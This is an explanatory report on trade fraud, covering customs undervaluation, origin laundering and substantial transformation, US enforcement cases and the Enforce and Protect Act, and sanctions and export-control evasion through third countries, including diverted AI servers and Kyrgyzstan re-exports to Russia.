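- Within 180 days, by November 30, it was to require importers to hold tangible assets in the United States, a bond, or both, and to raise the minimum bond.
- Besides facing the limits on continuous bonds, foreign importers are to lose access to informal entry, a simplified procedure for small shipments, according to Sidley's *President Trump Issues Executive Order to Enhance Customs Enforcement* (2026).

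Enforcement practice changed before the rules for importers. In July the Task Force reported that CBP was collecting on bonds, auditing more importers and seeking maximum penalties against brokers who repeatedly represent noncompliant clients. The new rules for importers were still instructions to the department on August 27, when the customs broker Shapiro summarized the order in *CBP 2.0* (2026).

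The asset and bond requirements are the part of the order that helps against undervaluation. A higher penalty floor means little to a company with no money, whereas a larger bond gives CBP a surety to bill. Neither helps CBP detect a false price. Honest firms will also bear the cost because, as Sidley notes, the order defines US importers narrowly and treats everyone else as foreign, including nonresident companies that have imported legitimately for years.

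### How Britain came to owe for cheap clothes

The largest undervaluation case took place in Europe, where a government had to pay for the lost duties. EU countries collect customs duties on the EU's behalf and pass most of the money on. From 2007 the European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF) warned them that shell companies were importing Chinese textiles and footwear at absurdly low declared prices, mostly well below $0.50 a kilogram and sometimes below $0.10.

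The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v United Kingdom* (2022) describes the method OLAF gave them for finding these shipments. For each of 495 product codes, OLAF calculated a "fair price" per kilogram by averaging import prices across the member states, leaving out extreme values. Half of that was the "lowest acceptable price", and any shipment declared below it deserved a check before release. Automated price checks, covered in later sections, develop the same idea.

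Several countries adopted the threshold, and the suspect trade moved to Britain. Officials there thought applying the threshold would be disproportionate given the volume of imports. By 2016 more than half of these Chinese goods entering Britain fell below the threshold, and OLAF attributed about 80% of the EU's losses from the fraud to Britain. Most of the cheap goods were bound for other member states.

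Britain did try to collect. After a joint operation in 2014 it sent 24 traders demands for more duty, then cancelled them all. Officials had calculated the sums from OLAF's fair prices instead of using the legal valuation methods, and by then the goods were gone, so nobody could establish what they had really been worth. A threshold can justify stopping a shipment, but the official must then ask the importer for evidence and, if still unconvinced, work through the fallback methods. (Chinese customs also took part in the 2014 operation, supplying export declarations to compare with the European ones. Applied to whole countries' trade statistics, that comparison gives the mirror gap, which a later section covers.)

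The European Commission sued Britain for €2.68 billion. It estimated this sum by taking every import declared below the lowest acceptable price, subtracting the declared value from the fair price and applying the duty rate to the difference. Suppose the fair price of a jacket is €10 a kilogram, the duty is 12%, and a trader declares 10,000 kilograms at €0.50 a kilogram. The missing duty is 12% of €95,000, or €11,400. Instead of the fair price, Britain proposed using the price at which normal-looking imports began to appear in its own data. If that price were €1.50, the missing duty would be only €1,200. Britain's estimate of the total was less than a tenth of the Commission's, and almost all of the difference came from this choice of price.

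On March 8, 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted a statistical estimate because Britain's failure to check the goods had made direct evidence impossible to obtain. It approved the fair price for 2015 to 2017 but reduced the volume of goods counted as undervalued. Britain had shown that 11.2% of legitimate imports by well-known retailers also fell below the threshold, so the judges counted only shipments that both sides' methods flagged. They rejected the roughly €1 billion claimed for the earlier years because the Commission's arguments covered only the cancelled demands, worth about £193 million.

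Britain's best argument was that smuggled clothes are probably of poor quality, so an average price overstates their value. This is plausible, and the judges did not really refute it. They found that Britain's 94 samples, many taken after the disputed period, did not represent the whole trade, and that a country that had failed to inspect the goods could not benefit from the lack of evidence. They also noted that the fraudulent declarations had lowered the average itself. The figure is a fair way to divide responsibility but a weaker measure of what the fraud cost.

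Reuters reported that Britain had paid about €2.6 billion by February 2023. The Institute of Export & International Trade's *UK settles long-running dispute with EU over fraudulent Chinese imports* lists the three installments. The Court had reduced the original claim, but the total still came close to it, probably because EU law charges interest at a rate that rises every month.

### The containers at Piraeus

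The European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO), which prosecutes crimes against the EU budget, is now investigating the same kind of trade. Its Calypso investigation targets networks that allegedly brought Chinese goods into the EU, mainly through the Greek port of Piraeus, with false documents that understated their value or misdescribed them. After raids in June 2025, the office seized 2,435 containers, mostly of e-bikes, textiles and footwear, and charged six people, including two customs officers, according to the EPPO's *Investigation Calypso* (2025). OLAF supplied intelligence that helped identify shell companies among the importers. If the charges against the officers hold up, better price thresholds would not have been enough at Piraeus, because officers must also act on the alerts.

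*Largest Container Seizure in the EU* (Riehle, 2025) reports that the seized goods were worth €250 million and that at least €25 million in duty was lost on the e-bikes alone. Greek authorities and the EPPO were widening the inquiry in April 2026, according to *Greece and EPPO's Operation Calypso Expose €400M Piraeus Customs Fraud* (Greek Reporter, 2026). By August, the estimated losses had reached at least €350 million in duty and €450 million in value-added tax over eight years or more, according to *EU fraud probe uncovers €800m losses, auctions seized e-bikes for millions* (The Brussels Times, 2026). That month, French authorities auctioned more than 10,000 of the seized e-bikes and scooters for €1.85 million, about 0.2% of the estimated losses.

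## Origin laundering and real production abroad

An importer who used to declare China as the country of origin and now declares Vietnam may be lying, or may have found a supplier that really makes the goods in Vietnam. Many cases fall in between, with factories that do some of the work in Vietnam and buy the rest from China, so judges and officials have to decide how much work is enough to change a good's origin.

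### The name, character or use test

The substantial transformation test, which determines the origin of a good made in several countries, takes much of its wording from a 1908 Supreme Court case about beer corks. Anheuser-Busch had imported corks, cleaned and coated them for bottling, and claimed that this amounted to manufacturing them in the United States. The Court disagreed because manufacture required a new article with a "distinctive name, character or use", and cleaning and coating the corks had not produced one.

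No court has settled how much weight each of those words carries, and two decisions from the early 1980s show how much the results can differ. In *Uniroyal v. United States* (1982), a company imported leather shoe uppers from Indonesia so that an American manufacturer could attach the soles. Adding the soles gave the product a new name and made it usable as footwear. The Court of International Trade nevertheless found no substantial transformation, because the upper was already the "very essence" of the shoe, and attaching a sole took much less time and money than making the upper.

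*Belcrest Linens v. United States* (1984) concerned Chinese cloth that arrived in Hong Kong already embroidered and stenciled with cutting lines. Workers there cut it and sewed it into pillowcases. The Federal Circuit held that the pillowcases were products of Hong Kong, even though all the fabric was Chinese and its use had already been decided in China.

The two results can be reconciled, since a shoe upper is already most of a shoe, while a bolt of cloth is not yet most of any finished product. But a lawyer would have had a hard time predicting both. Congress later wrote separate origin rules for textiles, and the general test still governs most other goods.

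### Fixed rules in USMCA

Negotiators of trade agreements have tried to replace this judgment with rules that an accountant could apply. Under USMCA, a good that contains materials from outside North America must meet the rule for its own tariff code. Some rules require a tariff shift, meaning that every outside material must have a different tariff code from the finished good. Others set a minimum regional value content, which importers often calculate like this:

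Regional value content = (price − value of outside materials) ÷ price × 100

A $100 blender with $55 of Chinese parts has a regional value content of 45%, so it would fail a 60% requirement. Passenger cars must reach 75% under a similar formula based on cost.

These rules are more predictable, but they settle only whether a good gets the agreement's lower rates. CBP still applies the substantial transformation test to decide whether a good from Mexico is subject to the Section 301 duty on Chinese goods. In 2018 it ruled that certain electric motors assembled in Mexico from Chinese parts should be marked as Mexican but were also subject to the duty. The importer of such a motor can truthfully give two countries of origin for it, depending on which law applies.

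### From a relabeled carton to a relocated factory

Suppose a Chinese company sells the $100 blender to Americans through Mexico, the USMCA rule for blenders requires 60% regional value, and all the materials from outside North America are Chinese. The figures below are invented.

| What happens in Mexico | Chinese content | Regional value | Meets the 60% rule | Origin by substantial transformation |
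|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabeled carton: new labels and invoices | $98 | 2% | No | China |
| Kit: workers screw finished parts together | $85 | 15% | No | Almost certainly China |
| Assembly with much foreign content: workers mold the housing, build the circuit board and fit a Chinese motor | $55 | 45% | No | Disputed |
| Relocated factory: workers make nearly everything | $20 | 80% | Yes | Mexico |

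Relabeling a carton clearly does not change the origin of the goods inside. The Trade Fraud Task Force says that neither repacking nor simple assembly meets the threshold for substantial transformation. *Energizer Battery v. United States* (2016) supports that view of assembly. Energizer assembled a military flashlight in Vermont from about 50 parts, nearly all of them Chinese. The Court of International Trade held that this did not make the flashlight an American product, because the parts arrived finished, each with a predetermined use, and the assembly was not complex enough to transform them.

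The boundary therefore lies somewhere among the assemblies with much foreign content, and it depends more on what the workers do than on how much of the price is Chinese. If they solder loose components onto a bare board, the importer has a good argument, and CBP has often accepted it for electronics. If the board arrives finished and they only enclose it, the argument is weak, even though both blenders might contain $55 of Chinese parts.

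The reasoning in the flashlight case is also open to the objection that almost every modern component has a use decided before it leaves the factory, so a strict reading would deny a new origin to most electronics assembly, however skilled. But a loose reading would reward what the White House calls "screwdriver factories", which it describes as designed less for manufacturing than for shifting origin. This mattered less when the duty on most goods was about 3% and a wrong answer often meant the wrong origin label. Now the answer can add 25 percentage points or more to the duty, under a test that judges developed for other purposes.

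An importer who buys from the relocated factory avoids the duty lawfully, and moving production out of China was one of the duty's aims.

### Lawful routing and circumvention

Transshipment alone does not change a good's origin. If a container of Chinese goods from Shanghai changes ships in Singapore, the transshipment is legal as long as the importer declares the goods as Chinese and pays the corresponding duty. Declaring them as Singaporean is origin laundering.

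Circumvention differs from origin laundering because the declared origin may be true. An antidumping order on Chinese goods would achieve little if producers could avoid it by doing a cheap final step in another country, so US law lets the Commerce Department extend the order to goods finished there. The department considers factors including whether the finishing is minor, how much of the value comes from the country named in the order, and how the companies are related.

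Solar cells are the best-known example. The United States has had antidumping and countervailing duty orders on Chinese cells since 2012. The Commerce Department treats a cell as a product of the country where a manufacturer forms its electrical junction, so a cell made in Vietnam from a Chinese silicon wafer counted as Vietnamese. In August 2023 the department found that five of the eight companies it had examined in Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam were circumventing the orders. It extended the duties to all four countries, though President Biden had already suspended the new duties until June 2024. The extended orders did not cover panels if their wafers came from outside China, or if no more than two of six other listed materials were Chinese. The circumvention findings did not necessarily mean that importers had lied.

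Circumvention findings can also cover redesigned products. In September 2026 the department found that a Chinese company had developed two engines to evade duty orders on small engines, according to Law360's *Commerce Says Chinese Co.'s Small Engines Skirting Duties*. An antidumping order leaves less room for tariff engineering than the tariff schedule does, because the department can consider why a company developed a product.

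A circumvention finding does not make earlier origin declarations false. Diamond Tools Technology made sawblades in Thailand by joining Chinese steel cores to Chinese diamond segments. It declared the blades as Thai, in line with the Commerce Department's earlier statement that the place of joining determined their origin. CBP still found evasion, but in 2022 the Court of International Trade held that the company had made no false statement for blades imported before the department began its circumvention inquiry.

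### The White House's "China-linked goods"

The White House report of August 2026 uses a wider category than any of these. It defines "China-linked goods" as goods that importers may not have declared as Chinese but that carry "substantial indicia of Chinese economic origin, control, or content". These signs include Chinese parts, production steps, suppliers, ownership, financing and shipping routes.

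Ownership and financing don't count in the name, character or use test. If a Chinese parent company owns the relocated blender factory and a Chinese bank paid for its machines, the blenders are Mexican under customs law but can still be China-linked. "True economic origin", the report's term for what importers should declare, also has no settled meaning in customs law.

The White House concedes that some of the trade that left China reflects legitimate changes in production, investment and sourcing, and it describes light assembly as a concern when it falls short of substantial transformation. It proposes checking factory capacity, labor and equipment in countries that mainly process goods, and container routes and storage times in countries that mainly route and re-invoice them. This is a sensible way to choose which suppliers to investigate, but the category is a much poorer measure of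 fraud. The more than 40 countries in the supposed network include Japan, South Korea and the whole European Union, and the widest estimate of the network's size may count goods that factories there really transformed.

The category could still affect the law. The administration's new trade agreements let a signatory "establish rules of origin necessary" to stop their benefits from going substantially to third countries. If the United States used that clause to limit Chinese content or ownership, some goods that now count as Vietnamese or Mexican could lose the agreements' lower rates. Baker Donelson's *Trade Enforcement Continues to Escalate*, a law firm's advice to clients, already recommends checking declared origins against ownership, component data and production capacity. That is prudent, but a supplier's failing the ownership check does not by itself mean the importer has broken an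 origin rule.

### Tungsten carbide, plastic bags and plywood

Prosecutors and government lawyers have mostly brought cases much simpler than these disputes. Typically, an importer declared that goods finished in one country were made in another.

In December 2025 Ceratizit USA, a North Carolina distributor of tungsten carbide for cutting tools, agreed to a $54.4 million settlement. According to the Justice Department's *Ceratizit USA LLC Agrees to Pay $54.4M*, the government alleged that the company knew its products came from China by way of Taiwan but declared them as Taiwanese from August 2020 to March 2024 to avoid Section 301 duties. The $54.4 million also covered wrong tariff codes going back to June 2015 and goods that lacked an origin mark. A whistleblower, Mark Stover, received about $9.75 million of the settlement.

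New York Packaging, which does business as Redi-Bag USA, and its chief executive, Jeffrey Rabiea, settled for $7.3 million in July 2026. The government alleged that they knowingly declared Chinese-made plastic shopping bags as products of Hong Kong, avoiding an antidumping duty of up to 77.57%. The Justice Department's settlement agreement dates the conduct to between December 2015 and July 2018. The department's *Redi-Bag USA and CEO Agree to Pay $7.3M* alleges that the two had employees cover up "Made in China" markings, hid the origin from their own customs broker, and had orders canceled after learning that customs would inspect them. A former sales representative brought the case.

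Neither settlement includes a finding of liability.

Other defendants have admitted to crimes or gone to prison. The Task Force lists a plastic resin distributor that paid $6.8 million over false origin claims after voluntarily disclosing the problem, and whose former executive pleaded guilty. It also describes a Florida couple who each received 57 months in prison for evading more than $42 million in duties on plywood. They used shell companies, declared false countries of origin and wood species, and moved goods into new containers in third countries to hide where they came from.

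### Jewelry from Jordan

The largest alleged loss in these origin cases involves an ordinary duty of only a few percent. In November 2025, federal prosecutors in New Jersey charged UBS Gold, an Indonesian jewelry company, along with its co-owner and two employees, with conspiring to evade more than $86 million in duties on more than $1.2 billion of jewelry. The case began with a criminal complaint, so what follows is the government's account, not a court's finding.

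Indonesian jewelry entered the United States duty-free until a preference program expired at the end of 2020. According to the IRS's *Indonesian jewelry company, co-owner, and two other employees charged* (2025), from 2021 the defendants sent jewelry from Indonesia to Jordan, which has a free trade agreement with the United States, and declared it as Jordanian. When the United States imposed new tariffs on both countries in 2025, they allegedly began shipping scrap gold from the United States to Jordan and describing it as American jewelry that needed finishing. They then allegedly swapped it for Indonesian jewelry, which they declared as made in the United States. Because gold did travel to Jordan in this account, a customs official who confirmed that shipment would not have detected the swap.

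The tariffs in the 2025 part of the case are almost certainly the IEEPA duties, which the Supreme Court has since struck down. CBP had refunded $71.06 billion of them by June 29, according to APTA Passenger Transport's *CBP Distributes $71 Billion in Tariff Refunds* (2026). The government is still investigating violations of those tariffs, which puzzles some defense lawyers, according to Law360's *Gov't Probing Violations Of Trump's Illegal Tariffs, Experts Say*. A defendant may well argue that nobody can cheat the government of money it had no right to collect, but that would probably not end the jewelry case. At the 5.5% to 5.8% rate that prosecutors cite in two similar cases, the duty on $1.2 billion of jewelry would be roughly $66 million to $70 million even without the IEEPA duties.

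Those two cases were announced in Chicago in July 2026. According to the IRS's *Trade Fraud Task Force surpasses $1 billion in recoveries and charged losses* (2026), prosecutors charged the operators of Surya International with declaring Indian and Emirati jewelry as Singaporean on about 563 entries, avoiding more than $38 million in duties. They charged the owner of Barkha Wholesale with falsely declaring Oman or Singapore as the country of origin on about 242 entries, avoiding more than $13.6 million. Both cases were still allegations at the time of the announcement.

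An earlier jewelry case, which ended in a prison sentence, shows that a written request for proof of origin is a weak check on people willing to fabricate documents. Ravi Kapadia, a former accountant for an exporter in the United Arab Emirates, took part in a conspiracy to pass off jewelry from India and elsewhere as Omani. When CBP asked for proof of origin for one shipment, he and others created false documents, including a list of supposed employees with fictitious roles, according to the Justice Department.

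### The honey cases

The honey prosecutions show how origin laundering and misclassification can substitute for each other. Some importers, including clients of the broker Hung Yi Lin, declared Chinese honey as syrup. Others declared it as honey but gave a false country of origin. The 44-count Illinois indictment centered on the German trading group Alfred L. Wolff, which prosecutors accused of routing Chinese honey through other Asian countries. The indictment also included food adulteration charges, so the false papers allegedly let importers bring in food that the rules would have kept out, as well as avoid duty.

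The case then spread to American buyers. In 2013 two large honey processors, Groeb Farms and Honey Solutions, accepted deferred prosecution agreements over falsely declared Chinese honey. Groeb Farms paid $2 million and Honey Solutions paid $1 million. American prosecutors could reach these companies much more easily than exporters in China or executives in Germany.

### The Enforce and Protect Act

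Few companies have more reason to report a false origin than those that lose sales to it. The Enforce and Protect Act, which took effect in 2016, gives them a formal way to do so. It covers antidumping and countervailing duties only, so a competitor could not have used it against Ceratizit's alleged evasion of Section 301 duties. An investigation runs as follows:

1. An interested party, such as a domestic producer, a competing importer or a federal agency, files an allegation, and CBP decides whether to investigate.
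2. Within 90 days of opening the case, CBP decides whether there is reasonable suspicion of evasion. If so, it can impose interim measures, such as demanding cash deposits on further shipments.
3. CBP collects documents, sometimes visits the foreign factory, and issues a determination. The act requires it to finish within a year.
4. The losing side can ask for a fresh review by another CBP office, and then go to the Court of International Trade.

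CBP does not have to prove that the importer knew the declaration was false, so an honest buyer whose supplier lied still owes the duty. This makes cases under the act much faster than fraud cases, but also harsher on importers who had no way to inspect the factory.

Factory visits are the act's strongest tool against origin laundering. In one group of cases, investigators found mattress factories in Taiwan and Indonesia with no production, according to Fox Business' *Customs busts $400M trade duty-evasion ring involving China and others*. In 2026 they inspected facilities in Mexico, Thailand, India, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

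In July 2026 CBP announced that it had uncovered more than $1 billion in additional duties under the act, the most in the program's ten years. It had issued 14 determinations in 2026, on goods including solar cells, lumber, pipes and metal lockers, according to HSToday's *CBP Uncovers Record $1 Billion in Duty Evasion*. CBP said the duties were 300% above the annual average, which implies an average of about $250 million a year.

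These are duties owed, and CBP has not said how much it has collected, which matters a good deal if the importers are shell companies. CBP also gave no time frame for the total, though it appears to cover about the last year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP reports more than $1 billion in duties owed under EAPA*. Some cases do not involve a false origin. The Commerce Department (2026) filed its first allegation under the act in August 2025, against importers of steel threaded rod whose Indian origin was not hidden. CBP found that 14 importers had claimed a zero rate meant for other producers instead of the rate for their own producers.

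### Evidence that importers could not see

An importer needs to know the evidence behind a finding to contest it. For the act's first seven years, CBP often withheld that evidence because it included confidential business data from competitors or foreign factories.

In the leading case, Dixon Ticonderoga told CBP in February 2018 that a competitor, Royal Brush, was importing Chinese pencils through the Philippines and declaring them as Philippine. CBP agreed after an investigation that covered five entries, but it relied partly on information it had redacted from the documents it gave Royal Brush. In July 2023, the Federal Circuit held in *Royal Brush Manufacturing, Inc. v. United States* that this violated due process and that CBP's own regulation entitled the company to rebut the information with evidence. Judge Timothy Dyk called it a clear violation "in and of itself" (quoted in Bodden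 2023, *Federal Circuit Holds Importer's Due Process Rights Violated in EAPA Case*).

The decision did not clear Royal Brush of evasion. A blogger who had just complained that the process was stacked against importers predicted in Customs Law's *CAFC* (2023) that the ruling would have a major effect on how these cases work. In January 2024 the Federal Circuit granted the government's request to send back a case against another importer, Skyview Cabinet, for reconsideration in light of the ruling, according to Trade Law Daily's *CAFC Grants US Remand Request in EAPA Case to Consider 'Royal Brush'* (2024).

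Mayer Brown (2023) expected CBP to adopt something like the protective orders that the Commerce Department uses in antidumping cases, and CBP did so in March 2024. These orders let the importer's lawyers read the confidential evidence but not show it to their client. The lawyers can now challenge a claim that a factory in the Philippines could not have made so many pencils, but the importer, who buys from that factory and might know why the claim is wrong, still cannot see the figures behind it.

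## Evasion of sanctions and export controls through third countries

Some sales are illegal whatever duty the importer pays. Sanctions forbid or limit dealings with a country, company or person. Export controls restrict where sellers may send particular goods, many of which are "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Someone who wants to get machine tools to a Russian arms factory, or restricted AI servers to China, lies about the destination, the end user or the buyer's ownership rather than the duty, usually to authorities in the exporting country.

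### Familiar techniques, different gains

Evaders of sanctions and export controls use much the same techniques as tariff evaders. Some misdeclare the goods, as when importers declare honey as syrup. A British company director tried to ship eight military thermal-imaging sights to Hong Kong as low-value cameras and was sentenced to more than two years in prison, according to the February 2026 issue of *Sanctions and Export Controls Update*, a monthly roundup from the Institute for Financial Integrity, a compliance-training organization. Others use intermediaries and re-export, as in origin laundering, except that the third country hides where the goods are going instead of where they came from. German prosecutors, for example, allege that a state lawmaker sent a vehicle crane to Belarus in 2022 and declared Kazakhstan as its destination.

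In the earlier worked example, a false origin saved $25,000 in duty on a $100,000 container. A sanctions evader instead profits from a price premium, the extra amount that buyers cut off from their normal suppliers will pay. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) found that the unit value of exports from Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan to Russia rose by around 70% under the sanctions of 2022. At that rate, $100,000 of goods would bring in an extra $70,000 to cover freight, middlemen and the risk of arrest. This is only a rough guide, because unit value is a shipment's value divided by its quantity, so it also rises when buyers choose more expensive models.

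A tariff evader can save no more than the duty, but the premium that buyers pay for sanctioned or controlled goods has no such limit and should grow as controls tighten. Successful enforcement therefore makes the remaining trade more profitable. It also means the buyer gets fewer goods for the money, so the higher profits are not an argument against enforcement.

The governments involved also have different interests. In a tariff case, the importing country loses revenue and has its own officers at the port. A sanctioned country wants the goods to arrive, and the third country may earn a good deal from the trade. Chupilkin and colleagues estimate that the extra trade from advanced economies was equivalent to 8% to 11% of GDP in Armenia and Kyrgyzstan in 2022. Only the exporting country has a strong reason to find out who the end user is, and the goods are abroad by the time anyone could check.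 The seller may know no more than its government does.

### Telling diversion from ordinary growth

Diversion means that goods leave for a permitted country and end up with a forbidden buyer. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, EU and UK exports to Russia more than halved, while their exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan jumped. All three countries belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can move from them to Russia with few checks.

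Economists at Brookings, a Washington think tank, judged the boom in exports to the region too large to be explained by local demand, but acknowledged that their evidence was circumstantial. Some of this trade was probably lawful, because many Western companies left Russia voluntarily, which gave traders in neighboring countries a reason to resell goods that no sanction covered.

Chupilkin and colleagues deal with this by taking a triple difference. They compare the growth of exports to the three countries with the growth of exports to the rest of the world, and then ask whether the gap is wider for goods under EU sanctions than for other goods. These invented figures for Armenia show the arithmetic:

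| EU exports | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned goods to Armenia | $10 million | $30 million | 3 times |
| Other goods to Armenia | $10 million | $20 million | 2 times |
| Sanctioned goods to the rest of the world | $1,000 million | $1,200 million | 1.2 times |
| Other goods to the rest of the world | $1,000 million | $1,000 million | 1 time |

Relative to the rest of the world, exports to Armenia grew by a factor of 2.5 for sanctioned goods (3 ÷ 1.2) and 2 for other goods (2 ÷ 1). Sanctioned goods therefore rose an extra 25% (2.5 ÷ 2 = 1.25), which neither the general growth in exports to Armenia nor worldwide demand for those goods explains.

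The real data cover monthly exports by six-digit tariff code from 2017 to 2023. In these data, the extra rise was 20% to 45%, depending on the type of good. Exports of the two groups of goods had moved together before the war. New routes appeared within two to four months of the sanctions.

The method has errors in both directions. It understates total rerouting because it subtracts the growth in unsanctioned goods, much of which also went on to Russia. But it also counts a whole six-digit code as sanctioned even if the ban covers only part of it. Champagne and prosecco share a code, for example, but only champagne was under sanctions, so some of the "sanctioned" exports were legal to send to any country.

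Export records also don't show where the goods ended up, so Chupilkin and colleagues compared what EU countries and Britain recorded as exports with what the three countries recorded as imports. The two figures were close until 2021. In 2022 the ratio of imports to exports fell by more than 40 percentage points, and it fell further in 2023. Over $2 billion of goods went missing in each year. For one customs code covering engine parts, recorded imports fell from 95% of recorded exports to 17%. The goods had probably stayed in Russia while supposedly crossing it, which is cheaper than trucking them to Central Asia and back. About half of the abnormal exports to the three countries never appeared in their import records.

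Local importers could also widen such a gap by undervaluing goods, but it would be odd for them to start all at once in 2022 and to undervalue sanctioned goods more than others. The researchers found no similar change in the EU's trade with India, which trades heavily with Russia but does not border the customs union.

False tariff codes seem to have mattered less in sanctions evasion than in tariff evasion. EU sanctions cover X-ray machines for non-medical uses but not dental ones, so an exporter could in principle declare one as the other. Chupilkin and colleagues tested for this with 1,379 codes close to sanctioned ones and found no sign that misclassification played an important role overall. The likely reason is that exporters can declare a false destination instead. If a machine may legally go to Kazakhstan, the exporter can describe it accurately.

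### How much of the lost trade came back

Trade through the three countries replaced only a small part of what Russia had lost. Western exports of sanctioned goods to them rose by about $5 billion over March to December of 2022 and 2023, less than 10% of the fall in direct exports from the EU and Britain to Russia. But for more than 450 products, the extra exports to the three countries equalled more than half of the fall, and for portable computers they exceeded it.

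Evasion through Turkey, the Gulf states and Hong Kong is harder to measure. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, follow 50 types of "common high priority" goods, the ones that matter most to Russian weapons production. They explain that these hubs already import so many of the goods from Western countries that nobody can attribute a rise to evasion, and their data don't include the United Arab Emirates. Russian customs records partly solve the problem because they list trademarks. Using these records, Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues found in *Decision to leave* that sales of Western-branded goods by intermediaries in neutral countries offset about 20% of the drop in Western trade. That study excludes the customs union, so it covers different routes from the 10% figure.

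Russia replaced more of its imports by changing supplier, mainly to China and Turkey. Neither country joined the sanctions, so a Chinese factory selling its own product to Russia usually doesn't need to deceive anyone. According to Risinger and Hilgenstock, China's share of Russia's high-priority imports rose from 25–30% before the war to about 75%. For processors and certain other integrated circuits, however, Hong Kong replaced Western suppliers, and exporters there may well be reselling Western-made chips.

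Even with these new suppliers, the total value of Russia's high-priority imports fell by more than half for an extended period, while its arms industry was expanding. In *Working Around Sanctions*, however, Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) found that countries outside the sanctions had fully replaced the supply of two thirds of strategic products. Much of the difference probably comes from the use of different measures, since a tally of products gives a minor component the same weight as a processor. The fall in value is the better guide to what Russia's factories lost, though a small number of diverted chips can matter a lot in a missile. Ukrainian authorities regularly find Western components in Russian weapons.

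### What Russia pays

Estimates of the premium Russia pays vary widely. Risinger and Hilgenstock put it at about 300% for high-priority goods from China in 2025, so Russia paid about four times as much per item as China's other customers. But they find that Russia's premium over the world price, across all suppliers, was below 50% for most of the war. Chupilkin and colleagues, whose data end in 2023, found that sanctions added only 10% to 15% to the unit values of Chinese dual-use and industrial goods sold to Russia, relative to unsanctioned ones.

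The 300% estimate measures the whole price gap between Russian and other buyers. That gap includes the premium Russia already paid in 2021, perhaps because its factories bought better models or smaller quantities. A Bank of Finland study instead measured how prices changed. Between 2021 and 2024, prices of export-controlled Chinese goods rose 87% for Russia and 9% for other countries, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025), so Russia's price rose by about 72% relative to everyone else's. This is probably the fairest measure of what the sanctions added, though it can't show how much of the rise came from Russia buying better products.

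According to Fortune (2025), the value of China's ball bearing exports to Russia rose by 76% over the same years while the quantity fell by 13%, so the unit price doubled. Turkish exporters charged Russia 25% to 55% more for sanctioned goods, compared with their other exports.

### Servers, can machinery and aircraft parts

In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people, including employees of the chip designer Nvidia and the server maker Super Micro, in a case involving 130 AI servers with Nvidia B300 chips. According to the August issue of the Institute for Financial Integrity's *Sanctions and Export Controls Update* (2026), 74 of the servers reached customers in China, some directly and some through Indonesia or Japan, and customs officers intercepted the other 56.

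Taiwan has no law that directly makes exporting AI hardware a crime, so the prosecutors charged eight of the defendants with breach of trust and document forgery. They allege that the group conspired to get around its companies' compliance controls as well as US trade restrictions. If that is right, a seller's checks on its customers are weak protection against its own staff. The 43% interception rate comes from a single case that investigators already knew about, so it can't show how many servers get through elsewhere.

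In a second chip inquiry, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security is investigating a carrier, Apex Logistics, over 47 suspected shipments in 2024. Apex, a Singapore-based unit of the shipping group Kuehne+Nagel, may have carried Super Micro servers with Nvidia chips from the United States through Southeast Asia and Hong Kong to China. It has confirmed that it is cooperating, and the bureau has not announced any finding. A penalty would be the first for a transport company over the illegal AI chip trade.

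The same bureau fined Container Manufacturing, an Ohio company, $1 million for sending parts for can-making machinery to a Russian buyer between March 2023 and March 2025. The parts were worth $264,721 and traveled through intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates and Turkey that concealed the buyer. The company kept shipping after a bank warned it that the transactions probably broke US law.

Banks may be a better check here than customs officers. Chupilkin and colleagues found a much smaller extra rise in exports to the three customs-union countries for goods that traders usually buy with letters of credit. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay the seller, and the banks on both sides must check the customers before issuing or confirming one.

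Few of these cases have gone to trial, but in August a court convicted a Florida-based former employee of the Russian airline Aeroflot on all 12 counts in a scheme to export nearly $1 million in aircraft parts to Russia. He and a partner had told American suppliers that the parts were for the United Arab Emirates and China.

### The EU's ban on two products for Kyrgyzstan

The EU often responds to diversion by restricting sales to individual companies. Its sanctions package of April 23, 2026 added to its list 60 entities that support Russia's arms industry or help evade sanctions, 28 of them outside Russia, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia* (2026). A trader can get around such a list by registering another company.

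The same package activated the EU's anti-circumvention tool for the first time. The tool lets the EU ban exports of a named product to an entire country where the risk of re-export to Russia is particularly high and persistent. The Commission's *Questions and Answers on the 20th package of sanctions against Russia* denies that the measure is a sanction against Kyrgyzstan, but it may also prevent legitimate Kyrgyz workshops from buying European machine tools.

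The ban covers machining centers, which make high-precision metal parts, and switching and routing equipment, which can be used for field communications and drone telemetry. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026) justifies the ban on the grounds that, in the first ten months of 2025, Kyrgyzstan's imports of high-priority goods from the EU were almost 800% higher than before the war, and its exports of such goods to Russia were 1,200% higher. The EU's sanctions envoy had asked the Kyrgyz authorities several times to stop the re-exports. Rises this steep usually start from a small base, which would fit Risinger and Hilgenstock's finding of little large-scale diversion through the customs union.

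Their figures support focusing on network equipment but not on a single country. Network equipment accounts for almost all the growth in Western exports of wireless-communication goods to the customs union. But Kazakhstan is the most common destination in suspected schemes there, and the main sources of the extra equipment include the United States as well as Sweden and Latvia. An EU ban on exports to Kyrgyzstan would leave the route through Kazakhstan open and would not cover American exports. In *SCAP and FFE call on the EU to ban exports* (2026), the campaign group Freedom for Eurasia calls for the EU to stop sending Kyrgyzstan any of the key high-priority goods, but this broader ban would still not cover Kazakhstan.

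### Kyrgyzstan closes companies

Kyrgyzstan responded in July, when its Justice Ministry shut down 50 companies at once, according to BlackSeaNews' *Кыргызстан начал ликвидацию компаний, включенных ЕС в пакет санкций против России*. In August the government forced another 19 into liquidation, and state-owned banks cut ties with more than 140 firms. These totals are hard to reconcile with the economy ministry's count of only 52 companies that had stopped work by October 20, according to BlackSeaNews' *У Киргизстані через ризик санкцій припинили роботу понад 50 компаній*.

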